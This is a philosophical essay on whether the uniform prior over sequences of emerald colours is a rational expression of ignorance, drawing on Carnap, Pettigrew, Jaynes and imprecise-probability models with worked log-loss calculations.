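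### From no reason to equal numbers

Even if she ought to, it doesn't follow that she should assign equal numbers. Huemer acknowledges that his defence of indifference assumes that the amount of reason someone has is a quantity. If it isn't, she can have no reason to prefer A to B without having equal reason for each.

Peirce gave an example in which the same probability can rest on different amounts of knowledge. Someone takes a bean from a large bag and hides it under a thimble. You try to judge its colour by drawing beans from the bag, putting each one back. After a thousand draws, about half of them white, you say that the chance of a black bean is even, and you could bet on many such beans with some confidence. If you had said the same before drawing any, you would have had no such confidence. Peirce concludes that we need two numbers to express a state of belief properly, one for the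 probability and another for the amount of knowledge behind it. When we know nothing at all, he thinks we should say that the chance is "entirely indefinite". On this view, an honest and completely ignorant reasoner has no prior over the sequences.

A Bayesian can reply that one prior already contains both numbers, since how far the next observation would move the probability reflects the amount of knowledge. Under the Laplacean prior, a first green emerald moves the probability of green from 1/2 to 2/3. After a thousand emeralds, half of them green, one more green moves it only from 1/2 to about 0.5005. The reply works well for the Laplacean prior but badly for the uniform one, under which the probability never moves, as if the reasoner had already drawn an unlimited number of beans. This is one source of the charge that the uniform prior isn't really ignorant.

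Perhaps the reasoner has to choose some probabilities because she has to act. Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the Principle of Indifference*, argues that a person must use equal probabilities to minimise her worst-case expected loss. We can check this on two emeralds using log loss. With the uniform prior, she loses 2 bits whichever sequence occurs. Any other prior has a larger worst-case loss, because it gives at least one sequence a probability below 1/4, and she loses more than 2 bits if that sequence occurs. With the Laplacean prior, for example, she loses about 2.6 bits on GB.

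This reason for equal numbers doesn't depend on treating reasons as quantities, but it is a different kind of reason from the one the defender began with. Williamson separates a pragmatic version of the argument, about losses, from an epistemic version, about inaccuracy. He argues that the epistemic version conflicts with evidentialism, roughly the view that what someone should believe depends only on her evidence, and he finds evidentialism plausible enough to prefer the pragmatic version. But the defender wanted to be honest about her evidence, and the pragmatic version justifies equal numbers as protection against the worst case. Someone with the same evidence might accept a slightly worse worst case in order to do much better if the emeralds turn out to be uniform, and nothing in the evidence shows that this person is mistaken.

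### Carnap's objection and the sceptic's answer

Carnap objected that the uniform prior prevents learning from experience, in "striking contradiction to the basic principle of all inductive reasoning". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, it fails two of his later conditions: that observing an individual with some property should raise the probability that the next one has it, and that predictions should approach the observed frequency as the sample grows.

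The sceptic will answer that these conditions assume what is in dispute. She asked why 99 greens should raise her probability that the hundredth emerald is green, and Carnap replies that a measure on which they don't is inadequate. Howson's reading of Hume supports her. If every inductive inference needs unequal weights, a measure that learns must start with them, and Carnap put them into c* when he gave equal weight to each structure-description. He regarded the resulting preference for uniform worlds as an analytic replacement for the old metaphysical principle that nature is uniform, but the sceptic will say that he only moved the assumption into a definition.

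Wesley Salmon made a related objection to Carnap's whole programme. Groves (2015), in *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, describes it as a conflict between two attractive assumptions: that all distinct events are logically independent, which Salmon called "Hume's principle", and that observed instances make further instances more plausible. Groves confirms that the axioms formalising these assumptions are inconsistent. But he sides with Carnap's colleague John Kemeny, who replied that an inductive logic doesn't have to include both. This clears Carnap of inconsistency, but the sceptic can still ask why Carnap kept the assumption about instances and gave up the one about independence.

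Carnap did not claim to have an answer that would satisfy her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted Hume's basic point to the end of his life, and thought a proof that induction must succeed "neither possible nor needed". He aimed instead to show that one method was more suitable than another for a given goal. In 1952 he compared an inductive method to a saw or a car, which its owner may replace if he is no longer satisfied with it. But this doesn't help against someone with the uniform prior. If a forecasting rule has predicted the colours of 99 emeralds correctly, she still gives its next prediction a probability of 1/2 of being correct, so its record gives her no reason to switch to it. Carnap had also conceded that for any two inductive methods, there are possible worlds in which the first does better than the second. He later moved towards choosing methods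 on theoretical grounds rather than by their track record.

I think the sceptic is right that Carnap's objection doesn't refute her. The objection is stronger given his aim, which was to make precise the concept of confirmation that scientists already use. A measure on which no number of observed instances ever supports a prediction about the next one clearly fails to capture that concept. The sceptic can agree and still ask scientists to justify the concept.

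But a defender who calls the uniform prior the right default has to show that the ignorant reasoner should adopt it, not just that nobody has refuted it. Each of her arguments for this needs a further premise that an equally ignorant person could reject: that reasons come in amounts, that differences between sequences never matter, or that avoiding the worst case comes first. She also has to accept very unwelcome results. Huemer points out that if inductive scepticism is true, he has no reason to think that putting his hand in a fire will hurt. If each trial can only end in pain or no pain, then even after a thousand trials that all ended in pain, the uniform prior gives pain a probability of one half on the next one.

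## The view that it is coherent and permitted but useless

A more modest view is that an ignorant reasoner may rationally adopt the uniform prior but need not. The prior is permissible because someone who holds it never contradicts herself. But many other priors are permissible too, and this one is useless to anyone who wants to make predictions about emeralds or act on those predictions.

### No certain loss, and no rival that always does better

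The best-known test of coherence uses bets. Suppose a reasoner will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if a claim is true, at a price equal to her probability for the claim. Her probabilities are incoherent if some set of these trades, called a Dutch book, would lose her money however things turn out. For example, if she gives probability 0.6 to an emerald being green and 0.6 to it being blue, she will pay 1.20 for two tickets of which exactly one pays out, so she loses 0.20.

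A reasoner with the uniform prior can't be guaranteed to lose money by any bundle of trades at her own prices. Ten emeralds give 1,024 possible sequences, which she treats as equally likely. If a claim is true in 300 of them, a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true costs her 300/1,024. That is also the ticket's average payout over all the sequences, so her average gain is zero. The same holds for every other ticket, so her average gain on the whole bundle is zero too. If the bundle lost money in every sequence, that average would be negative, so she must at least break even in one of them.

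She is also safe if she trades after seeing some of the emeralds, provided that she conditions. Suppose instead that she starts with the uniform prior but plans to raise her probability for green to 0.8 if the first emerald is green. Before seeing it, she sells a bookmaker, for 0.50, a ticket that pays 1 if the second is green, on the condition that the sale is cancelled if the first is blue. She also buys from him, for 0.15, a ticket that pays 0.30 if the first is green. If the first is green, she gains 0.15 on the ticket she bought but loses 0.30 by buying back the other for 0.80. If the first is blue, she loses the 0.15 she paid, so she ends up 0.15 down either way. She can coherently keep the uniform prior only if she does not plan to learn from the emeralds.

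Another test uses accuracy in place of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* introduces it with a rule for choosing between actions. One action strongly dominates another if it has greater utility in every possible state of the world, and nobody should choose a strongly dominated action. The same rule can apply to degrees of belief, with accuracy as the utility. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* reports James Joyce's 1998 proof that, for any measure of inaccuracy that meets certain conditions, an assignment that breaks the axioms of probability is less accurate than some coherent one, whatever the world is like. If the measure is squared error, the reasoner who gives 0.6 to both green and blue has a total error of 0.52 whichever colour comes up, and she would have had 0.50 if she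 had given 0.5 to each.

Under log loss, every other prior has a higher loss than the uniform prior on at least one sequence. So no other prior dominates it in this way, and it is the safest choice in the worst case.

Huemer's comparison with a fair coin in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* gives a shorter proof of coherence. The sceptic's probabilities match the objective chances of the coin's outcomes. Those chances obey the probability axioms, so her probabilities must be coherent. The comparison shows only that her probabilities are consistent with one another, so she doesn't have to believe that a coin toss decides the colour of each emerald.

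### Stove's charge of incoherence

The philosopher David Stove claimed in 1986 that inductive scepticism is incoherent. Huemer notes that Stove's argument assumes that certain prior probabilities are not extreme, and that a sceptic, as Huemer defines the position, can avoid the argument.

An argument of this general kind is easy to build. Let H be "all 100 emeralds are green" and E be "the first 99 are green", and suppose the sceptic says that E leaves the probability of H unchanged. H entails E, so

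P(H | E) = P(H) / P(E).

Unless the sceptic gives H a probability of 0 or E a probability of 1, the result is greater than P(H) and she has contradicted the axioms. But someone with the uniform prior denies only that E raises the probability that the hundredth emerald is green, and Huemer defines scepticism by this kind of denial.

An opponent could also require the sceptic to give nonzero probability to the hypothesis that each emerald independently has a 0.99 chance of being green. A sceptic who did so could not hold the uniform prior over sequences of every length. But the axioms of probability don't require anyone to give that hypothesis nonzero probability, so a sceptic who refuses is still coherent.

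*An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* sets out another of Stove's arguments, which relies on sampling and doesn't accuse the sceptic of incoherence. A sample is representative if its share of green emeralds is within 0.01 of the share in the population. At least 99 per cent of all samples of 250,000 are representative, whatever the population is like. Stove concludes that any particular sample of that size has a probability of at least 0.99 of being representative. The essay objects that this inference can fail for someone who knows more. For example, if an urn contains 999 white balls and one black ball in a compartment of its own, someone who knows she is about to draw from that compartment shouldn't give white a probability of 0.999.

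The uniform reasoner can make a similar reply. She accepts that most samples are representative but treats an all-green one as an exception, because under her prior the colours of the sample count as further information. Stove would have to show that she is wrong to use them this way, which doesn't follow from the statistical fact alone.

### Why she will not trade it for another

If a coherent reasoner uses the uniform prior to judge whether another prior would serve her better, she will always decide to keep the uniform one.

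This follows from a property of log loss called strict propriety: anyone with coherent probabilities expects them to lose less than any others would. Let P be the reasoner's own prior and Q a rival. On a sequence s, Q loses log2(P(s)/Q(s)) bits more than P does, so by the reasoner's own lights the expected excess is

Σ P(s) log2(P(s)/Q(s)).

For any positive x, −ln x is at least 1 − x. Setting x = Q(s)/P(s) shows that the sum is at least (Σ P(s) − Σ Q(s))/ln 2, which is zero because both priors add up to 1. The sum equals zero only if P and Q are the same.

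For 100 emeralds, we can calculate how much worse the uniform reasoner expects the Laplacean prior to do. She expects to lose 100 bits herself. The Laplacean prior divides 1/101 equally among the C(100, k) sequences that have k greens, so on any of them it loses log2(101) + log2 C(100, k) bits. Under the uniform prior, the probability of k greens is b(k) = C(100, k)/2^100, the binomial distribution with n = 100 and chance 1/2. Rearranging gives log2 C(100, k) = 100 + log2 b(k). The average of −log2 b(k) is the entropy of this binomial distribution, about 4.37 bits. The Laplacean prior's expected loss is therefore

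log2(101) + 100 − 4.37 = 6.66 + 100 − 4.37 = 102.29 bits,

or about 2.29 bits more than the uniform prior's.

This average hides very large differences between sequences.

| Greens in 100 | Probability of that count (uniform) | Laplacean loss in bits | Uniform loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.080 | 103.0 | 100 |
| 60 | 0.011 | 100.1 | 100 |
| 70 | 2.3 × 10^−5 | 91.3 | 100 |
| 90 | 1.4 × 10^−17 | 50.6 | 100 |
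| 100 | 7.9 × 10^−31 | 6.7 | 100 |

The Laplacean prior does better whenever the number of greens falls outside the range 40 to 60, and its loss is more than 93 bits lower if every emerald is green. But the uniform reasoner gives the count only a 3.5 per cent chance of falling outside that range, so she expects the Laplacean prior's small losses near the middle to outweigh its rare gains. By contrast, someone with the Laplacean prior expects to lose about 74.9 bits himself and the uniform reasoner to lose 100.

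After 99 green emeralds, she has lost 99 bits and he has lost about 6.6, but she puts the difference down to luck and still expects her next forecast to do better than his. He now gives green a probability of 100/101. She thinks blue is as likely as green, so she expects him to lose 3.34 bits on the hundredth emerald and herself to lose 1.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that can rewrite itself. If it judges each proposed change by the expected accuracy of its later forecasts, calculated with the uniform prior, it will reject the Laplacean prior. It will also reject a mixture that gives a small weight to an inductive prior, because it expects even that to make its forecasts less accurate.

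In *Grades of Inductive Skepticism*, Skyrms (2014) describes a dogmatist who is sure that a coin is biased towards heads. If the true chance of heads is 1/4, he will never find out. Yet he is certain that he will learn the true chance, because he is sure that it is above 1/2. The uniform reasoner is confident in herself in the same way. She is certain that the share of green in an endless series would settle at 1/2, as she forecasts.

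She could still drop the prior without using it to justify doing so. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, observes that people sometimes abandon their whole way of forming opinions, perhaps after a psychological crisis or after realising that it is an arbitrary product of their upbringing. He calls such a choice "arational", because they are giving up the perspective from which they make decisions. Until then, he says, a person judging by her own credences (her degrees of belief) will rate keeping them as best when no new evidence comes in, and conditioning as best when it does.

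### Tickets, free data and policies

Suppose that before each emerald someone offers a ticket that costs 0.60 and pays 1 if the emerald is green. The uniform reasoner expects each ticket to return 0.50, so she declines every one, even after 99 greens. Someone with the Laplacean prior also declines the first ticket, but after one green emerald he assigns probability 2/3 to the next being green, so he starts buying. If all 100 are green, he buys 99 tickets and makes 39.60. The uniform reasoner makes nothing, and she thinks each of his purchases was a bad bet that happened to pay off.

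She can also lose money steadily. If the tickets cost 0.40 and every emerald turns out to be blue, she will buy all 100 and lose 40. This isn't a Dutch book, because she would have made money if enough of the emeralds had been green. Coherence protects her only from bets that lose in every possible sequence, so she can still lose in the one she actually sees.

Her prior also makes much free information worthless. Information has value for a decision when it might lead someone to choose differently. *Epistemic values and the value of learning* (Myrvold 2012) discusses a theorem that learning something at no cost never has negative expected utility. But it can have zero expected utility. Suppose each reasoner gets one chance to buy a ticket on the hundredth emerald for 0.60, and can look at some of the other emeralds first. With the Laplacean prior, a look at one emerald is worth about 0.033,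 because half the time it will be green, and buying the ticket then has an expected profit of 2/3 − 0.60. A look at all 99 is worth about 0.079. The uniform reasoner will decline the ticket whatever she sees, so neither look is worth anything to her. She would pay up to 0.20 to see the hundredth emerald itself, since half the time she could then buy the ticket for a certain profit of 0.40.

The uniform prior is even less useful to an agent that cares only about its inputs and thinks they will be uniform whatever it does. If the agent with the eight-pixel camera gets a reward for each frame equal to the number of white pixels, it expects a reward of 4 per frame whether it stays still, turns towards a lamp or walks into a cupboard. Over n frames every policy has an expected reward of 4n, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. The uniform reasoner at least had a reason to decline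 the 0.60 ticket, because her payoff depended on what she bought as well as on the emerald.

Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves a related result about AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a weighted mixture of possible environments. If only rewards from a fixed number of steps count, there is a mixture, the "indifference prior", under which every policy is optimal, so AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties. The result no longer holds if the prior stays the same but later rewards also count. With the uniform prior over inputs, the policies tie however many steps count.

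The failure to learn comes from the prior, not from conditioning. Yudkowsky argues that learning needs both a good prior and a way to update on the evidence. Someone who starts with the uniform prior and conditions perfectly gives every emerald a 1/2 probability of being green. So does someone who starts with the Laplacean prior and never conditions, because that prior also gives each emerald a probability of 1/2 before any observations.

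### From required to permitted

Pettigrew used to think that rationality requires someone without evidence to divide her confidence equally among the most specific possibilities she can distinguish, and he defended this principle of indifference in 2016. Myrvold (2019), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objected that the resulting probabilities make it impossible to learn from experience. He argued that anyone who thinks such learning should be possible has grounds to reject "cognitive conservatism", the principle on which Pettigrew's defence relied.

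In his later book, Pettigrew treats the choice of a prior as a decision made without probabilities. For each prior, the reasoner ranks the possible outcomes from most to least accurate and decides how much weight to give each place in the ranking. If she weights all places equally, or gives more weight to the bad outcomes, the rule requires the uniform prior. If she gives more weight to the good outcomes, she can adopt a prior that favours some possibilities over others. Pettigrew thinks rationality permits many attitudes to this kind of risk, so people with the same evidence can rationally start from different priors.

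He tests the view on an urn that contains either one green ball and three purple ones or three green balls and one purple. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. There are eight possibilities, because either urn could produce any of four sequences of colours. Suppose the reasoner gives each possibility a probability of 1/8, and the first ball is green. Four possibilities remain, each with a probability of 1/4. She still gives each urn a probability of 1/2, even though the mostly green urn produces a green ball three times as often as the other. She also still gives a probability of 1/2 to the second ball being green.

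To repair this, Pettigrew considers the Principal Principle, which tells a reasoner to match her probabilities to the chances. Supposing that one ball in four is green, she should give green a probability of 1/4. If she follows this rule and starts by giving each urn a probability of 1/2, a green first ball lowers the probability of the mostly purple urn to 1/4 and raises the probability that the second ball is green to 5/8.

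Some philosophers think rationality requires the repair, because the repaired prior has a lower expected loss, given the urn's chances, whichever urn it is. Under log loss, its expected loss in this example is about 2.62 bits with either urn, while the uniform prior always loses 3 bits. Pettigrew accepts this but doesn't find the argument compelling, because a person can reasonably worry about how inaccurate she will actually turn out to be. If the urn is mostly green but both balls are purple, for instance, the repaired prior loses 5 bits. He isn't confident how to choose between judging a prior by its expected loss and judging it by its possible actual losses, and he allows both.

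In *Priors that Allow You to Learn Inductively*, Pettigrew (2022) concludes that rationality must permit the uniform prior, "however little we like the consequences of adopting" it. But he no longer thinks rationality requires it of everyone, and that requirement was Myrvold's main complaint. This answers Myrvold only in part, because Pettigrew's rule still requires the uniform prior of anyone averse to the risk of inaccuracy. Such a person could learn from observing emeralds only by first becoming more willing to take that risk.

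### Whether coherence is enough

Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, thinks this leaves out much of what rationality demands. Suppose you are stranded on an island, and the first 17 birds you see are all green. You should be somewhat confident that the next one will be green too. If you got your probabilities by conditioning, you must have started by giving more weight to worlds where such patterns continue than to worlds where they break. Schwarz distinguishes structural demands of rationality, such as coherence, from substantive ones, such as treating 17 green birds as evidence of more green birds. The uniform prior is coherent but fails this substantive demand.

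The same permissive standard allows stranger priors. Pettigrew's rule never favours one possible world over another, so if it allows a prior that learns from the birds, it also allows a reshuffled version on which 17 green birds make it very likely that the next one is blue. Schwarz doesn't think the Principal Principle can rule out such priors, because people have to learn about birds and much else without well-defined chances to match.

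A subjective Bayesian, who holds that coherence is the only general constraint on a prior, can reply that Schwarz asks too much of a theory of probability. Howson regards the rules of probability as conditions of consistency, much like the rules of deductive logic. If all emeralds are blue and this is an emerald, we can deduce that it is blue, but we can't settle by logic alone whether all emeralds are blue. Nor can we use probability theory alone to choose our starting assumptions. On this view, the uniform reasoner starts from different assumptions and draws the right conclusions from them.

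A subjective Bayesian can still criticise someone who holds the uniform prior. If he has the Laplacean prior, he expects her total log loss over 100 emeralds to be about 25 bits higher than his. He can advise everyone to ignore her forecasts, but he can't say that she has made an error in reasoning. Skyrms thinks that coherent people may be sceptical about each other's probabilities but not about their own.

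Howson's comparison with logic is a good defence of coherence as a standard of consistency, but it doesn't show that rationality demands nothing more. We call people unreasonable for their starting assumptions as well as for their inferences. In *An alternative model of permissivism about epistemic risk*, Schwarz sketches a position on which a rational person should give low probability to sceptical scenarios, including those in which observed patterns stop, though there may be no precise answer to how low. This would permit a range of priors but exclude the uniform one. If someone with the uniform prior asks why she should expect patterns to continue, Schwarz's norm doesn't give her a reason, because it already assumes that she should.

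A subjective Bayesian does not have to defend such a norm, but he has to be equally lenient with other people. Pettigrew accepts that someone could rationally believe a conspiracy theory about vaccines, provided the theory is consistent, she gave it a high enough prior and she conditioned on all her evidence. He would condemn her on moral grounds if she acted on that belief by destroying a clinic's vaccines.

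## The view that it is a strong assumption and not a state of ignorance

Someone may be rationally permitted to hold the uniform prior even if she is wrong to call it ignorance. She has no idea which sequence of colours will occur, but she is very confident about what it will be like. Suppose 10,000 emeralds are about to arrive from a mine she has never heard of. She is about 95 per cent sure that between 49 and 51 per cent of them will be green, and would stake 20 to win 1 on it. Someone with the Laplacean prior gives the same claim a probability of about 2 per cent, because only 201 of the 10,001 equally probable counts of green emeralds fall in that range.

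### Why equal weights fix the share of green

Her confidence comes from counting sequences and giving each one the same weight. Only one sequence of 10,000 emeralds has no greens, while about 1.6 × 10^3008 have exactly 5,000. About 95 per cent of sequences are between 49 and 51 per cent green.

The law of large numbers explains why this majority grows with the length of the series. If each green emerald counts as 1 and each blue one as 0, the uniform prior gives each emerald an average of 1/2 and a variance (the average squared distance from the average) of 1/4. Because the emeralds are independent under this prior, their variances add, so the number of greens in n emeralds has a variance of n/4 and a standard deviation of √n/2. Dividing by n gives the standard deviation of the share of greens, 1/(2√n). This is 0.05 for 100 emeralds and 0.005 for 10,000, so with 10,000 emeralds the range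 from 0.49 to 0.51 extends two standard deviations either side of one half.

| Emeralds | Share of greens from 0.49 to 0.51 (uniform) | The same (Laplacean) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | all but about 2.5 × 10^−10 | 0.020 |

If the series is endless, she gives probability 1 to the share settling at exactly one half, while the Laplacean prior gives that probability 0. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the share after n emeralds differs from 1/2 by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The probability that the share is ever that far from 1/2 after a given point is at most the sum of these bounds from that point onwards, which approaches zero as the point moves further along the series. For ε = 0.01, the probability of this happening after the first 100,000 emeralds is at most about 0.00002. The same argument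 works for any ε above zero.

She is just as confident about other statistics. She gives each emerald an even chance of differing in colour from the one before, so she is about 95 per cent sure that between 49 and 51 per cent of neighbouring pairs will differ. She assigns a probability of less than one in 200 million to a run of 40 greens somewhere among the 10,000. A geologist who knew that emeralds from one seam tend to share a colour would find these opinions bizarre.

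Entropy, which measures how evenly a prior spreads its probability, shows the tradeoff she has made between evenness over sequences and evenness over the number of greens. Over sequences of 10,000 emeralds, the uniform prior has 10,000 bits of entropy, the maximum, and the Laplacean prior has about 7,220. Over the number of greens, the uniform prior has only about 7.7 bits, while the Laplacean prior has 13.3, the maximum.

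### A monkey with a fair coin

Jaynes describes a "binomial monkey" that tosses balls into an urn with a known chance of red. The uniform prior is right for someone who knows that the monkey is equally likely to pick either colour. This suggests that the uniform prior describes a known random mechanism, and that someone who adopts it without evidence of such a mechanism is claiming knowledge she doesn't have.

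Two emeralds are enough to show how much she is claiming. Suppose she thinks that each emerald has the same chance θ of being green, independently of the others, but she doesn't know θ. Her probability that the first is green is the average of θ over the values she considers possible, and her probability that both are green is the average of θ². The uniform prior sets these at 1/2 and 1/4. The variance of θ is therefore

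1/4 − (1/2)² = 0,

so she must be certain that θ is exactly 1/2.

The defender can reply that she never assumed a mechanism, or even that the emeralds are independent. She considered every way of distributing probability over the sequences, including many on which one emerald's colour reveals the next, and independence followed from weighting them all equally. That fairly describes how she reached the prior, but she now accepts exactly the same bets on emeralds as someone who has examined the monkey's coin. Like that person, she would not change her prediction for the next emerald after seeing a thousand green ones.

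### Maximum entropy and stated information

A defender of the uniform prior might still cite Jaynes for support. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, starts from the requirement that people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. Among the priors that agree with that information, he recommends the one with the highest entropy, because it "assumes the least". The information has to be "testable", meaning that there is a procedure for deciding whether any proposed prior agrees with it. For example, "the parameter is less than 6" is testable, but the news that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the parameter might exceed 100 is not.

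A prior has maximum entropy only relative to some stated information. If the information is just that each of ten emeralds is green or blue, maximizing entropy gives the uniform prior. If it also includes that the expected number of greens is nine, maximizing entropy gives each sequence a probability proportional to e^(λg), where g is its number of greens and λ is a constant set to make the expected number nine. This probability is a product with one factor for each emerald, so the prior is that of someone who is sure that each emerald independently has a 0.9 chance of being green. As with the uniform prior, seeing some of the emeralds doesn't change her probabilities for the rest.

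Jaynes's requirement doesn't settle whether the uniform prior expresses ignorance. It requires the same information to lead to the same prior, but it also allows different information to lead to the same prior. A person who knows only the list of colours and a person who knows about the monkey could therefore share a prior without violating it. However, someone who chooses a prior by maximising entropy can still end up with very strong opinions, as happens under the constraint of nine greens.

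People who fit maximum-entropy models to data get predictions that depend on the data. This is consistent with the claim that a maximum-entropy prior never learns, because they do more than condition the prior. After 99 greens in 100 emeralds, they require the expected share of greens to equal the observed share, so they give the next emerald a 0.99 probability of being green. Conditioning the uniform prior on the same emeralds would leave that probability at 1/2. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), calls making expected values match observations "completely unmotivated in logic or probability theory".

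Shalizi also explains when maximizing entropy works. Suppose each of 10,000 emeralds weighs 1, 2 or 3 carats, and every possible list of weights has the same probability. If we then discard the lists whose average isn't 2.5 carats, in nearly all the remaining lists about 12 per cent of the stones weigh 1 carat, 27 per cent weigh 2 and 62 per cent weigh 3. These proportions have the highest entropy for that average, so maximizing entropy is a quick way to get the result of conditioning a flat prior. But if the reasoner learns only that the first 100 stones average 2.5 carats, conditioning still leaves her with equal probabilities for the three weights of the next stone. The two methods agree when the constraint describes the whole population, but differ when it describes a sample and someone applies it to the rest.

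### Every precise prior is confident about something

The defender has a better reply, which is that her critics also make a strong assumption. Someone with the Laplacean prior has no opinion about how many of the 10,000 emeralds will be green, but he is more than 95 per cent sure that the share of greens among the first 5,000 will be within 0.02 of the share among the second 5,000. He has never seen an emerald either, so he has no evidence that the second half of the series will resemble the first.

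Observation cannot correct him on this point either. If the first 5,000 emeralds are green and the next 5,000 are blue, he gives the next emerald a probability of 1/2 of being green, as he would if the colours had been thoroughly mixed, because his prior makes the order irrelevant.

Weatherson's *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* (2015) discusses a more general version of this trouble, which he credits to Gordon Belot. For a certain class of problems, no rational method of forming beliefs seems likely to get the answer right, yet a Bayesian with a single precise prior must be certain in advance that she will get it right.

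The defender is right that the critic's charge also applies to his own prior, so it gives no reason to replace the uniform prior with the Laplacean one. But the charge does weaken her original argument that equal weights on sequences honestly express knowing nothing. If every precise prior includes firm opinions about emeralds, an ignorant person who adopts one has to defend those opinions or stop claiming to be merely ignorant. Weatherson instead takes Belot's argument as a reason to give up precision, because it doesn't neatly extend to people who use more than one prior.

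### A set of priors that stays wide

The proposal is to represent ignorance by a set of priors. The reasoner conditions each prior separately on what she observes, and she definitely holds an opinion only if all of them agree on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* motivates this by asking how strongly you should believe that global temperatures will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080 and, if the answer is 0.75, why it should not be 0.75001.

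Flat priors have another fault on this view. Adding red to a list of two possible colours lowers the uniform prior's probability for green from 1/2 to 1/3. An ignorant reasoner's opinion about green arguably shouldn't depend on how finely someone divides the alternatives. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof by statistician Peter Walley that only one coherent model meets this condition while also treating the outcomes alike. That model lets the probability of green range from 0 to 1.

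Such a reasoner avoids the uniform prior's certainty about frequencies, but she may learn no more than it does. The beta priors over an unknown chance of green show why. Each has two positive parameters, a and b, which work like a number of imaginary greens and blues seen in advance. After g greens in n emeralds, it predicts

P(next green | data) = (a + g) / (a + b + n).

The Laplacean prior is the case where a and b are both 1. Now put every beta prior into the set, and pick any value x strictly between 0 and 1. For any finite data, some prior in the set gives the next emerald exactly that probability of being green. To find one, choose a large number M and let

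a = xM − g and b = (1 − x)M − (n − g).

If M is large enough, both are positive. The prediction then has numerator xM and denominator M, so it equals x.

Suppose she has seen 20 greens and no blues, and x is 0.01. With M = 3,000, the formula gives a = 10 and b = 2,970. Under this prior, the probability of green is about 0.003 at the start and (10 + 20)/3,000, or 0.01, after 20 greens. Each green emerald raises the prediction of every prior in the set, but the set always contains priors whose predictions have barely changed. The predictions therefore span the whole interval between 0 and 1 after 20 greens, or 20 million, just as they did before the first emerald.

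*Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) gives an even simpler case. You know that the marbles in an urn are either all green or one-tenth green, and you hold a set of priors whose probabilities for "all green" range from 0 to 1. Each green marble you draw and put back multiplies the odds of "all green" by ten. After four billion greens in a row, you ought to be confident that the urn is all green. But a prior that started at odds of 1 to 10^4,000,000,000 has only reached even odds, and others still give "all green" a probability near 0, so the range is still 0 to 1.

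Rinard also argues that the range is too wide even before you see any evidence. You should be more confident of drawing green from an urn you know to be all green than from a mystery urn. But if your set includes a prior that is certain of green from the mystery urn, you aren't definitely more confident. Leaving out the end points doesn't solve the problem. If the first urn instead has 999,999 green marbles and one white one, some priors in the set will still give green from the mystery urn a probability above 0.999999.

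Some philosophers accept the failure to learn. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, quotes James Joyce on a coin of unknown bias: "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance". Joyce argues that learning requires earlier views about how data should change your opinions, and a person who knows nothing has none. The inductive sceptic says something close to this about the uniform prior, though she uses a precise probability of one half.

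Vallinder thinks the problem is much bigger than one strange coin. If the evidence alone decides which priors belong in the set, then someone with no evidence must include nearly all of them. That person's probability for any claim about the world will then range from 0 to 1 until their evidence logically settles it. They can still say that four heads in a row are more probable than five, but they can't say that the sun will probably rise. Vallinder considers this a decisive objection to the view that a set of priors should contain every prior the evidence allows.

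### Limiting how stubborn the priors can be

Vallinder proves that excluding priors that start near 0 or 1 isn't enough to fix the problem. Suppose every prior in the set must start with a probability for green between 0.2 and 0.8. The beta prior with a = 400 and b = 1,580 starts at about 0.202, so it qualifies. After 20 greens, its probability for green is still only 420/2,000, or 0.21. A similar prior can be found for every value between 0.2 and 0.8 and for any finite data, so the set's range of probabilities never becomes narrower than 0.2 to 0.8.

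Vallinder suggests that learning becomes possible if neither parameter may be more than m times the other, for some fixed m. This restriction fails for the same reason. With m = 4, the prior with 400 imaginary greens and 1,580 imaginary blues is still allowed, because 1,580 is less than four times 400. The set of priors also needs a limit on the total, a + b.

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model uses a set of priors that all have the same strength, s. With two colours, the set contains every beta(a, b) prior for which a + b = s. After g greens in n emeralds, the predicted probability that the next emerald is green lies between g/(n + s) and (g + s)/(n + s). If s is 2, this range runs from 0 to 1 at the start, from 20/22 to 1 after 20 greens and no blues, and from about 0.59 to 0.61 after 60 greens and 40 blues. Its width is s/(n + s), which shrinks as the reasoner sees more emeralds.

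Piatti and colleagues call this state "near-ignorance", because the reasoner has no opinion about the next emerald but has opinions about other things. With s = 2, every prior in the set gives a probability of at least 2/3 that the first two emeralds have the same colour, while the uniform prior gives 1/2. So she expects emeralds to resemble each other before she has seen any. Her predictions also depend heavily on the strength, s. With s = 200, the probability that the next emerald is green still ranges from 0.09 to 1 after 20 greens, and her ignorance gives her no reason to choose s = 2 instead.

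More surprisingly, Piatti and colleagues proved that the model learns only if observation is perfect. If every reading has some chance of being wrong, however small, the range of probabilities that the next emerald is green returns to the whole interval from 0 to 1, and no number of readings narrows it. Suppose a colour meter makes one mistake in a thousand and has just given 20 green readings. If all the emeralds were blue, the probability of 20 mistakes would be 10^−60. But the set includes a prior that started by giving green a probability of 10^−70, and under that prior 20 mistakes are still the more probable explanation. With a perfect meter, one green reading would have ruled out a chance of green of exactly 0, and the probability this prior gives to green would have had to move away from 0.

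Such a tiny error rate hardly affects a single ordinary prior, so statisticians usually ignore it. Excluding the extreme priors would remove the problem, but the set would no longer start with the full range from 0 to 1. Since real instruments make mistakes, Piatti and colleagues suggest looking for models of weak belief that are stronger than near-ignorance.

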